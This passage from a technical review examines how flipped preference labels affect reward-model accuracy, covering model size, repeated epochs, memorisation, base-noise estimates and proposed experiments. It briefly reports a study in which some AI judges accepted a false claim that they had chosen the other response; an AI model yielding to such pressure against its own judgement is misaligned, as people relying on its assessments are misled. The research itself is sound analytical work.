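| Llama2-7B | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

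At face value, the table supports the memorisation argument. On three of the four datasets, both 7B models kept a smaller share of their peak accuracy than either smaller model. But the means don't fall steadily with size, and the one low mean is mostly due to Llama2-7B's results on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF.

Some of the pattern may come from measuring accuracy as a percentage of its peak, which tends to fall further for models that start higher. If two models each lose a quarter of their above-chance accuracy, one that starts at 65% ends at 61.3%, or 94.2% of its peak, while one that starts at 75% ends at 68.8%, or 91.7% of its peak. This gap is about as large as the gaps between small and large models on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, so those two columns are not evidence that size affects tolerance of flipped labels.

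The low HH-RLHF result for Llama2-7B is harder to explain this way. If that model peaked at 70%, TinyLlama would need to have peaked at about 58% for both to keep the same share of their above-chance accuracy. That seems too low, because Wu's much smaller DeBERTa reached about 67% on the same dataset.

SafeRLHF is also a problem for the data-efficiency argument. The losses predicted from the value of extra data covered roughly the same range as the measured losses, but the models with larger predicted losses tended to have smaller measured ones. One of the 7B models had the lowest gain per doubling of data, 2.4 points, which predicts a loss of about 6 points at p = 30%. One of the smaller models had the highest gain, 4.7 points, which predicts a loss of about 12. If all four models peaked at 75%, the 7B models lost 7 and 11 points, and the smaller ones lost 4 and 6.

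So if the results are reliable, something other than lost data seems to have hurt the 7B models. It could be memorisation, but a learning rate that suited the small models better, or one bad run, would produce the same results.

Larger models may still be the better choice even if they lose a bigger share of their accuracy. On UltraFeedback, Llama2-7B would be more accurate than TinyLlama at p = 30% as long as its peak accuracy was at least 2.3% higher, for example 71.6% against 70%.

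### Prior tuning at the same size

Llama2-7B and Llama2-7B-chat have the same size and pretraining, and differ only in the chat model's later tuning. Yet their results on HH-RLHF differ by 13.8 percentage points, a larger gap than between any two models of different sizes on any dataset in the table.

This shouldn't be credited to tuning in general, because Meta used part of HH-RLHF to tune the chat model. The model had therefore already learned some of the dataset's preferences from correctly ordered labels before Shen and colleagues flipped any. On the other three datasets, the chat model's lead over the base model was small on average and inconsistent, at 0.3, −2.2 and 5.8 points.

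Earlier tuning of the starting model affects reward models trained on ordinary data. Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on differently tuned descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that abilities from earlier tuning appear to carry over. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat 70B ones built on Llama. Malik and colleagues didn't add label noise, but a well-tuned starting model would probably look robust in a flipping experiment, because some of its accuracy never depended on the flipped labels.

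This would be useful to a developer, but it isn't the same as learning better from noisy data. Training both versions at p = 50% would help to separate the two, because any reliable advantage there must come from earlier training.

### An encoder and a decoder

Wu suggests that capacity "modulates robustness", because the average margin halved at a much higher flip rate for Gemma-2-2B than for DeBERTa. Gemma has 23 times as many parameters, but the models also differ in other ways. DeBERTa is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, while Gemma is a decoder pretrained to predict the next word. Their pretraining data also differ, and Wu trained DeBERTa at twice Gemma's learning rate. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

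The halving point is also a poor measure of tolerance. In an ideal model, a clean margin of 4 halves at a flip rate of 10.5% and a clean margin of 1 halves at 23.5%, but the ranking stays the same in both cases. A larger model that is more confident because it predicts preferences better should therefore have a *lower* halving point, and Gemma's higher one doesn't show that its accuracy is more robust.

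Accuracy curves would be the right way to compare the models, but Wu gives exact drops for only one set, apparently DeBERTa, and shows Gemma's accuracy only in a plot. Wu also says that how size affects robustness is underexplored, and warns that larger models may learn subtler surface patterns that hide the damage from flipped labels.

Several studies share only one setting, HH-RLHF at p = 30%. DeBERTa, the smallest model, kept 93% of the accuracy it had without flipped labels there, and Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO, kept 92%. Together with the HH-RLHF column in the table above, these figures show no trend with model size, though differences in training could easily hide one.

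### The 2026 scaling-law study

Aouad and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained reward models from three base models in the Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 70B reward model supplied the "true" rewards in place of a human judge. The largest training set had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained every model on the comparisons in the same order, for one epoch and at the same learning rate.

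For the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The chance of a reversed label was almost 50% for a pair with nearly equal rewards but 1.8% for a pair with a reward gap of 4, whereas uniform flipping would have made it 33.6% for every pair. By this report's definition, the noisy dataset has a flip rate of zero, because its labels were drawn exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes people choose.

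The study's theorem on noisy labels concerns the reward that a language model can gain from M comparisons when it may move only a limited distance K (a KL divergence) from its starting point. With or without noise, the gain is at most

τ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2aM))),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and a is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The theorem also guarantees that some choice of comparisons achieves a gain of at least

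c × τ × √(min(K, log(a√(2M)))),

where c is a constant that depends on how noisy the labels are relative to τ. As the data and the permitted distance grow, the best guarantee becomes the same as without noise.

The proof compares each of about √(2M) responses with all the others and scores it by its share of wins. Each response is in so many comparisons that the errors average out, and the response with the most wins has a reward close to the highest. Because every response is compared with every other, adding uniform flips to these labels wouldn't change the order of the expected shares, so the argument should still work at any fixed flip rate below 50%.

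However, the theorem covers a method that scores each response from its own record of wins, without a neural network, so it doesn't show whether a large network tolerates noise better than a small one.

We can't tell that from the experiments either. The main results table includes noisy runs for the 0.6B and 1.7B models but not for the 4B one. It shows how well different formulas fit the growth of reward with M. For best-of-N sampling, the R² for the square root of log M fell with noise from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6B model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7B model. The curve evidently keeps its shape, but R² doesn't measure how much the noise reduced reward at each size.

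Peak reward may also change too little to show whether larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels. If uniform flips at p = 30% cut 300,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 48,000, the square root of log M would fall only from 3.55 to 3.28, or 8%. Any difference between model sizes would probably be even smaller. Held-out accuracy would be a more direct test.

### Other comparisons of size

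*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) has almost the right design. Coste and colleagues trained reward models from the Pythia family with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used 46,000 prompts and five epochs, with either no label noise or 25% of the pairs mislabelled. Because they were testing whether combining several reward models prevents a language model from exploiting the errors of one, their main comparison of sizes uses only the noisy data and measures the true reward after optimisation. It doesn't give the accuracy drop for each size.

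*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests ordinary reward models at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. These two models differ in both size and family, and the paper measures how often the final language model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

Random variation between training runs can easily look like an effect of model size. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies a related problem, reinforcement learning with a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. At a noise rate of 40%, Qwen3 4B first reached a peak score of 0.804 and Qwen3 8B only 0.769, which suggested that the smaller model was more robust. When the researchers ran more seeds of the 8B model, its average peak rose to about 0.817, above the 4B model's score. They decline to call either size more robust. Shen and colleagues' table shows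 gaps of similar size, and they report no repeated runs.

### Above 7 billion parameters

Evidence on larger models is indirect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested noise at only one model size, using Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly larger than 7B. Malik and colleagues found that 70B reward models generally score higher than 8B ones on RewardBench 2, but they did not test noise.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer websites. They labelled the answer with more net votes as preferred. These labels presumably contain many errors, because votes are an imperfect guide to quality. Still, larger models did better on tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers, and on questions with known answers, more data helped mainly the larger models. On tests of subjective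 preference, neither larger models nor more data consistently improved results. The researchers suspect that some of these tests reward style, while style had less influence on the larger models' judgments.

Large models can thus learn well from imperfect labels when the dataset is huge and training lasts one epoch. This is mild evidence against the worry that they mostly memorise the errors. But Wang and colleagues didn't vary the amount of noise, so noise might still reduce a 72B model's accuracy more than a 1.5B model's.

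OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found signs of both expected effects. It trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller models that used many orders of magnitude less computing power. One task was predicting the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch, as the larger model learned the smaller one's mistakes. Yet the larger the model being trained, the less it agreed with those mistakes.

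The errors in that study follow a pattern because they come from a model with consistent weaknesses. Uniform random flips have no pattern, so a large model could reproduce them only by memorising individual pairs. We therefore can't use the early fall in accuracy to predict the effect of such flips.

### A design that would answer the question

A good test would use base models from one family, without later tuning, ideally ranging from about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model would train for one epoch on the same pairs with the same flips, at rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 45%. The experimenter would tune the learning rate separately for each size and flip rate, since a shared setting could favour some sizes. The results should include both raw accuracy and how much above-chance accuracy each model keeps.

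To separate the two expectations, the experimenter should also train each model on smaller sets without flips. At p = 30%, the matching set would have 16% of the pairs, because the flipped dataset is about as informative as that many unflipped pairs. If a larger model loses less accuracy on both the flipped and the small set, data efficiency is the likely reason. If the larger model does much worse on the flipped set than on the matching small set, and this gap widens with model size, memorisation is the better explanation. The experimenter could confirm this by checking how many of the flipped training labels each model reproduces.

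Comparing how well reward models of different sizes tolerate flipped labels would require a large test set. In Wu's experiment, DeBERTa models trained with and without 30% flips ranked about a fifth of the 8,552 test pairs differently. That disagreement rate and test set size imply a standard error of about 3 percentage points in the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps after flipping. Two model sizes would have to differ by roughly 8 points for the difference to stand out, and variation between seeds would raise that threshold. With 50,000 test pairs, the threshold would fall to a little over 3 points, and several seeds per size might be enough to detect a difference that large.

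## What repeated passes over flipped labels do

Each extra epoch gives a reward model another chance to memorise individual wrong labels. Wu's reward models trained on each pair once, but several of the models in the noise tests above trained for two to eight epochs. Flipping may therefore have lowered their accuracy both by removing information and by giving them wrong labels to memorise.

### Why a second pass differs from the first

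During the first epoch, the model scores each pair before training on its label. A wrong label can then affect other pairs only through features they share, where the correct labels counteract it. Suppose everyone agrees on every pair, p is 30%, and the model has reached the ideal margin of 0.85. Each flipped pair has a gradient of 0.7 and each correct one 0.3. In a hundred pairs, 30 × 0.7 equals 70 × 0.3, so the gradients cancel and the shared features stop changing.

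A pair also has features that no other pair shares, such as an unusual name or phrase. The first pass teaches the model a weak association between these features and the recorded label. Updates from other pairs don't cancel this association, so later passes with the same label strengthen it. After enough passes, a large network can assign a high probability to every recorded label, including the flipped ones.

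Once the model has learned the general pattern, this is the only way left to lower the training loss. A model with a margin of zero on every pair has an average loss of 0.693. The table shows the lowest average loss a model can reach when it can't tell flipped pairs from correct ones, again assuming that everyone agrees on every pair.

| Flip rate p | Lowest training loss without memorising | Share of the possible reduction that requires memorising |
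|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.500 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.611 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.673 | 97% |

In real preference data, people do not always agree on which response is better. If they split 75/25 on every pair and each pair has one label, memorising accounts for 81% of the possible reduction in training loss even without flips, and for 97% when 30% of labels are flipped. Repeated passes can therefore cause memorisation on ordinary data too.

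Memorising labels does not reduce held-out accuracy if the model ties them to features that never recur. It does reduce accuracy when a test pair resembles a memorised one, because the model then behaves like the learner that copies the label of the most similar pair. Suppose this happens on half of the test pairs, while a majority of 15 labels decides the rest. The share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps falls from almost 100% to 90% at p = 10%, from 99% to 80% at p = 20%, and from 90% to 65% at p = 30%. The flat left side of the curve starts to slope, and the curve gets closer to a straight line as copied labels decide more of the test pairs.

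Training accuracy can show whether a model has memorised flipped labels. Random flips don't depend on the text, so a model that has memorised nothing can match at most about 1 − p of the labels in a large training set, where p is the fraction flipped. A model that matches 80% of them at p = 30% must have memorised some of the flips.

### A comparison that occurs only once

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate the problem with three options. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 wins each comparison 73% of the time, so the single comparison with option 3 has a 27% chance of being wrong. Flipping 30% of the labels would raise that to 41%.

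If training continues until the training loss reaches its minimum, the thousand comparisons produce a sensible margin because their wins and losses push it in opposite directions. The single comparison has no opposing result to offset it, so the margin between options 1 and 3 grows without limit in the direction of its label. If the label is wrong, option 3 ends up with the highest score.

Training for one gradient step from equal scores avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that each option's score is then proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has about 462 more wins than losses without flips and about 185 more at p = 30%, while option 3 has either one more or one fewer. Option 1 therefore ranks first regardless of the single label. The scores are still crude, since option 3 scores far above option 2 although the two are equally good.

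Most pairs in a preference dataset are like the single comparison, because the same two texts rarely appear together more than once. The example exaggerates the danger because its three options share no features, whereas a neural network can learn about one text from others. But it explains why stopping training early can help even when the training loss is still falling.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to update the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, the new label is a weighted average of the old label and the model's own prediction, with a weight of 0.7 on the prediction in their experiments with language models. If a flipped pair's recorded winner has a predicted probability of 40%, its label drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the prediction stays the same, the next update lowers the label to 0.45, which favours the other response. A correct label with a predicted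 probability of 60% drops to 0.72 and then to 0.64. Most of the difference between flipped and correct labels disappears before the model can memorise it in later passes.

This works only for pairs the model already ranks correctly, and it weakens correct labels on the others. It can also go too far, since in the three-option setting the scores and labels stop changing only when all options score the same. The theoretical guarantee assumes that labels hardly change over the whole of training, which is not true with a weight of 0.7. The researchers returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch because a bad set of updated labels could harm the model.

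### Later epochs in practice

Zhu and colleagues trace the custom of training reward models for one epoch to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which noted that test loss can rise after the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rise in their own experiments on HH-RLHF, using labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6B reward model. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but test loss kept falling with updated labels. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training did not significantly reduce test accuracy.

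In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B for three epochs on two datasets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They did not flip any additional labels. Validation loss and accuracy were both best after the first epoch.

They measured memorisation directly by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and held out five times. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability the models gave its recorded label when they were trained on the pair, minus the average when they were not. High scores were rare, because the models could predict most labels without having seen them. The models had to memorise pairs that broke a simple rule, such as those where the annotator preferred the shorter response or a refusal. A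 3B model memorised slightly more than the 1B one.

Flipped pairs contradict the general pattern of preferences by design, so they should have high memorisation scores. If a model gives a flipped label a probability of 30% when the pair is held out and 90% after training on it, the score is 0.6. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA to train only about 2% of the parameters, and they cite research showing that this reduces memorisation, so training all of them might produce higher scores.

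Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language model of that name, gives the strongest warning about repeated passes. It describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data" and attributes it to high memorisation. The report doesn't give accuracy figures for the collapse or estimate how many labels were wrong.

Cohere addressed this by training in two stages on different data. The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which several reward models had relabelled together. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs and a peak learning rate of 0.000003, compared with 0.00004 in the first. When the models' label for a pair contradicted the human annotators' label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage.

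The labels were also probabilities instead of plain winners, with 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. This limits how far memorising a label can push the two scores apart. With a plain label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the scores grows, but with a label of 0.999 it is lowest at a margin of 6.9, and with a label of 0.8 it is lowest at 1.4.

Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help. They trained 120 reward models for one to three epochs. Of the 18 they list as the best for each combination of base model and data, eight were trained for two epochs. The table shows how the models in their first experiments scored on RewardBench 2, which they developed. The Tulu data are 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data are 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

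| Base model and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6% | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

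Two of the gains from a second epoch, 0.3 and 1.1 points, could be random variation. Malik and colleagues list two models trained for one epoch from the same base model, with the same data and learning rate, and their scores differ by 0.9 points. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are more convincing, as is the steady decline at the highest learning rate, where the safety score fell from 75.3% to 64.9%.

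Other tests of the models trained at that rate show less harm. After three epochs instead of one, accuracy was slightly higher on the original RewardBench (77.0% against 76.2%) and on RM-Bench (66.3% against 65.9%), but it fell from 62.5% to 59.5% on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses, the average score of the chosen responses on other benchmarks fell from 51.5 to 48.0.

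The drops on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection may be larger because both involve choosing among more than two responses. Memorisation adds errors to individual scores, and one bad response with an accidentally high score is enough to make the choice wrong. This is less likely with only two responses. If this explanation is right, the usual held-out accuracy on pairs understates the harm of extra epochs.

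### Three models with flipped labels

Malik and colleagues also flipped labels in the Tulu data to test robustness, and kept three of the resulting models as examples of bad reward models. They don't state the flip rates, but the scores are a good indication of them. The table compares these models with ones trained on the original labels. All of the models were trained for one epoch. Random guessing scores about 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the other three tests.

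| Learning rate and labels | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002, original | 55.6% | 76.2% | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| 0.00002, flipped | 42.0% | 67.9% | 56.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.000001, flipped | 21.9% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.000003, original | 60.0% | 78.8% | 66.9% | 63.5% |
| 0.000003, flipped | 6.1% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 36.2% |

The last model learned the opposite preferences about as well as the model above it learned the original ones. Reversing all its rankings would give 78.1%, 66.9% and 63.8% on the three tests with pairs, within a point of the scores with original labels. Its flip rate must have been far above 50%, and was probably close to 100%.

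The flipped model with the lowest learning rate scored close to chance on every test, as expected at a flip rate of p = 50%. The remaining flipped model kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy on RewardBench, 40% on RM-Bench and 98% on the Chatbot Arena votes. These results suggest a flip rate below 50%, but they vary too much across the three tests for a closer estimate.

The effects on a language model support this reading. Malik and colleagues used each reward model to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm. The language model's average benchmark score started at 54.1. It ended at 54.2 with the chance-level reward model, 38.0 with the reversed one and 56.4 with the third. With the matching reward model without flips, it ended at 60.7.

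Because all three flipped runs lasted one epoch, they can't show whether a second epoch would have helped or harmed them.

### Five epochs with known noise

The random-replacement experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* comes closest to testing noise and repetition together. The researchers trained models for five epochs and plotted their results on the noisy training labels and on validation pairs with the original labels. Both results got worse as more labels were replaced. When all the labels were replaced, the training results barely improved. They conclude that a model can't learn anything useful from purely random labels.

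The run with all labels replaced also suggests that five epochs caused little memorisation, because a model can fit purely random labels only by memorising them. The other runs are less informative because agreement with noisy training labels must fall as noise increases, whether or not the model memorises some of them. A perfect model that memorised nothing would match 79% of the seven-level labels with a quarter replaced, 57% with half replaced and 36% with three quarters replaced. Only training accuracy above these limits would prove memorisation, and the paper doesn't make this comparison.

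The same method can fit individual labels when they are real. In a separate experiment without added noise, an 8B model trained for five epochs predicted the exact level for 60.2% of its training pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs. Random labels evidently take longer to fit than real ones.

The five-epoch run was also short. The HelpSteer2 training set has 8,677 pairs and the batch size was 64, so five epochs amount to about 680 updates. Wu's models made 3,350 updates in a single epoch. The experiment shows that five passes don't always cause memorisation, but a higher learning rate or more passes might have caused it.

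Coste and colleagues also trained reward models for five epochs on noisy labels (25% flipped, or 35% in one extra experiment), but they don't report how repetition affected accuracy. They give a validation accuracy range of 60–75% without separating noisy from noiseless training, and they plot validation loss only for models trained without noise.

Another of their results fits the memorisation account. Averaging the scores of five reward models prevented best-of-N sampling from exploiting the models' errors when the labels had no noise, but not when 25% were wrong. All five models trained on the same wrong labels. If each had memorised them, averaging would cancel the random differences between models but keep the shared errors. Shared errors could also arise without memorisation, and only a comparison with one-epoch models could distinguish the two explanations.

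### Why a second epoch can help or ruin a model

The learning rate is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results. In Malik and colleagues' experiments with the Tulu model and data, a second epoch raised the score at the two lower learning rates and reduced it at the highest. A model trained at a low rate may still be learning the general pattern during its second pass, while one trained at a high rate has little left to learn except individual labels. The learning rate in Cohere's first stage peaked at twice the highest rate Malik and colleagues used. If the collapse happened at a similar rate, the two findings are compatible, although the batch sizes may also have differed.

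Some disagreement comes from measuring test loss in some cases and accuracy in others. Test loss can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same, because memorisation tends to increase margins and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. If every margin is 0.85 in size, its average loss is 0.61. If every margin is 4, the loss is 1.22, but accuracy is still 70%. A report that a model overfits after one epoch may therefore describe only its confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy was also best after one epoch.

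An epoch is a poor unit of comparison when the same responses appear in several pairs. When an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking produces six pairs, so the model trains on each response three times in one epoch. This repetition could speed up memorisation, but the overlap between pairs can also counteract a flipped label. If a flip puts the worst response above the best, the four other pairs that include either response still support the correct order.

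Base noise may also matter. A single AI judge labelled the Tulu data, and its mistakes probably follow a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn without memorising individual pairs. Human annotators make more erratic mistakes, so the model has to memorise more pairs to fit them. This would explain why two epochs worked well on the Tulu data, but nobody has tested it by changing only the source of the labels. The effect of dataset size is harder to judge, because a larger dataset gives the model more evidence for the general pattern but also more updates per epoch.

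### Crossing flip rate with number of epochs

None of the studies cited here trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model at several flip rates and for several numbers of epochs, then scores it on unflipped pairs. A simple experiment could do this with 36 runs of five epochs each, covering flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 45%, two learning rates and three seeds. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up so that the checkpoint after each epoch can stand for a run of that length. With the usual declining rate, the first epoch of a long run isn't equivalent to a one-epoch run.

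Each checkpoint needs four measurements: accuracy and loss on unflipped test pairs, the average margin, and the share of flipped training labels that the model reproduces. If memorisation causes any decline in test accuracy, that share should rise as accuracy falls. The two simple learners also predict that extra epochs should do the most damage at around p = 30%. The gap in above-chance accuracy between a majority of 15 labels and a single copied label is 50 points there, compared with 20 points at 10% and 37 points at 40%.

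More epochs also mean more updates, so the experiment needs a control. On HH-RLHF, one model could train for four epochs on 40,200 pairs and another for one epoch on all 160,800. Both would receive the same number of updates at the same flip rate. The second model would also see more varied data, so the comparison should include p = 0, where no labels are flipped. If the accuracy gap between the two models is wider with flips than without, repeating wrong labels probably does more harm than having fewer pairs would explain.

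The same runs could test early stopping. The experimenter would set aside some unflipped pairs for validation, choose the checkpoint that is most accurate on them, and report its accuracy on a separate test set. If the best checkpoint comes earlier as p rises, and its accuracy matches that of the best one-epoch model, developers could avoid most of the damage by stopping early.

A developer with real data has no guaranteed clean pairs, but could pay for careful labels on a small validation set. A validation set with some flipped labels would also work on average, but it would have to be larger. At p = 30%, the developer would need about 12,500 pairs to choose a checkpoint as reliably as with 2,000 clean ones.

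## Errors in real preference data are not uniform

A flipping experiment gives every pair the same chance of a wrong label, but people and AI judges make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and often in the same direction. How well the accuracy curve describes a real dataset therefore depends on how many labels are already wrong and which ones.

### Estimates of base noise

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Wu takes this to imply base noise of 10–15%, but the simplest calculation gives a higher figure. If researchers and crowdworkers make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

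agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

An agreement of 63% then means that e is about 24.5%. Base noise of 10–15% would produce agreement of 74.5–82%.

However, people can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If opinion splits 75/25 on every pair and everyone reports their preference accurately, two people will agree 62.5% of the time. The 10–15% figure is possible, but the 63% agreement rate doesn't establish it, because both mistakes and differences in taste lower agreement.

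Noise estimates differ for other groups of annotators. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes an agreement rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers, which the formula converts to 16% noise. The 50 online participants in Wu's study agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which would mean 33% noise. They may have been less careful than the original annotators, and they saw only short responses.

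*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
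| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF can't be a uniform flip rate. If 39% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only about 61% of them. Wu's DeBERTa matched about 67.4%, and in *Learning Where It Matters* Pythia-2.8B reached 63.3% with DPO and 66.8% with the paper's own method. On 8,552 test pairs, chance might raise a perfect model's score one point above 61%, but not six. By the same reasoning, DeBERTa's score means that uniform base noise in HH-RLHF is at most about 33%.

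The 39% may come from how the responses were labelled. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, and the sample count of 321,600 is exactly twice that. Pan and colleagues study models that learn from labels on single responses, so they probably treated each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. But a chosen response may be poor and merely better than the alternative. Suppose half of all responses are good and pairs form at random. In half of the pairs, the responses are both good or both bad, so one of them gets the wrong label. A quarter of all responses would then look mislabelled even if annotators had made no mistakes.

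The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single responses, so this problem doesn't affect them. The gap between 6% and 39% is therefore probably due more to the format of the data than to how careful the annotators were.

The 61% limit rules out only errors that a model can't predict, not errors from a bias the model shares with the annotators. A tool such as Cleanlab would tend to miss these shared errors because its classifier can learn the same bias. Systematic errors can be large. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Finding the bug took manual inspection, months after the release.

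### Which labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models, all based on Llama 2 7B, on the same data in different random orders. They then averaged the ten margins for each pair, keeping their signs.

One prompt asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one gives an address, and the average margin is 9.16. Another prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind the user wants. The average margin for that pair is 0.0027, and neither label seems wrong.

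About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one, despite having trained on these labels. Some of these mismatches will be the models' mistakes.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and compared its labels with the original ones in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% in a group with margins near zero, and 95.6% in the group with the highest margins.

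GPT-4's 16.4% agreement with the labels in the lowest group suggests that most of those labels are wrong, but it doesn't show that errors are uneven. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its margin, so even uniform flips would collect in that group. The result for close calls is more informative. With uniform errors of 15%, a perfect judge would still agree with 85% of the labels on close calls. GPT-4 agrees with 54.4%, which is barely better than chance, so the human labels on these pairs, GPT-4's labels, or both must be close to random.

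AI judges can also be unreliable on contested pairs. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two responses, then replied as if they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Models were more likely to accept it when their original choice had contradicted the human label. Removing the reasons DeepSeek-R1 had given for its choice raised its acceptance rate from 1.5% to 51.7%. Ordinary annotation doesn't include such false claims, but the experiment shows how much an AI judge's answer can depend on the rest of its context.

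### Why the average error rate isn't enough

The theory for uniform flips also applies to each pair separately. An ideal model still ranks a pair correctly if that pair's chance of a wrong label is below one half, and reverses it if the chance is above one half.

Two datasets with the same average error rate can have very different effects. If every pair has a 30% chance of a wrong label, an ideal model with unlimited data loses no accuracy. If 30% of pairs are certain to have a wrong label, and the model can recognise them from their text, it will learn the reversed preference on all of them. If those pairs are otherwise typical, the model's accuracy falls linearly as their share grows. Uniform errors cause a similar linear fall for a learner that copies the most similar pair's label, but averaging over more labels reduces that loss, whereas it doesn't help when the wrong labels are concentrated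 in recognisable pairs.

### Flipping close calls or clear cases

Wu tested uneven errors by flipping the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the highest margins ("easy" pairs) or the 30% with the lowest ("hard" pairs). Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while flipping the easy pairs left it largely intact. Compared with the model trained on unflipped labels, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the hard flips, 23% after the easy flips, and 20.4% after uniform flips at the same rate.

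This is the opposite of what one would expect. The paper doesn't specify which model's margins it used to sort the pairs, or whether it ignored their sign.

If the hard pairs were selected by the size of the preference gap, ignoring its sign, they are close calls. Suppose people split 55/45 on the closest 30% of pairs and 90/10 on the clearest 30%. A model that learned the reversed preference on the close calls would drop from 55% to 45% accuracy on them, which would lower its overall accuracy by 3 points. Reversing the clear cases would drop accuracy on them from 90% to 10% and lower overall accuracy by 24 points.

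If the sorting kept the sign, the hard pairs are mostly those whose labels the sorting model disagreed with. Suppose it agreed with 70% of all labels. Flipping the lowest 30% would make it agree with every label, so a new model trained on those labels should learn much the same preferences as before. Flipping the highest 30% would make it agree with only 40% of labels, and a new model might learn the opposite preferences.

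Wang and colleagues found results that fit the second calculation. They sorted the training pairs by signed margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups improved accuracy.

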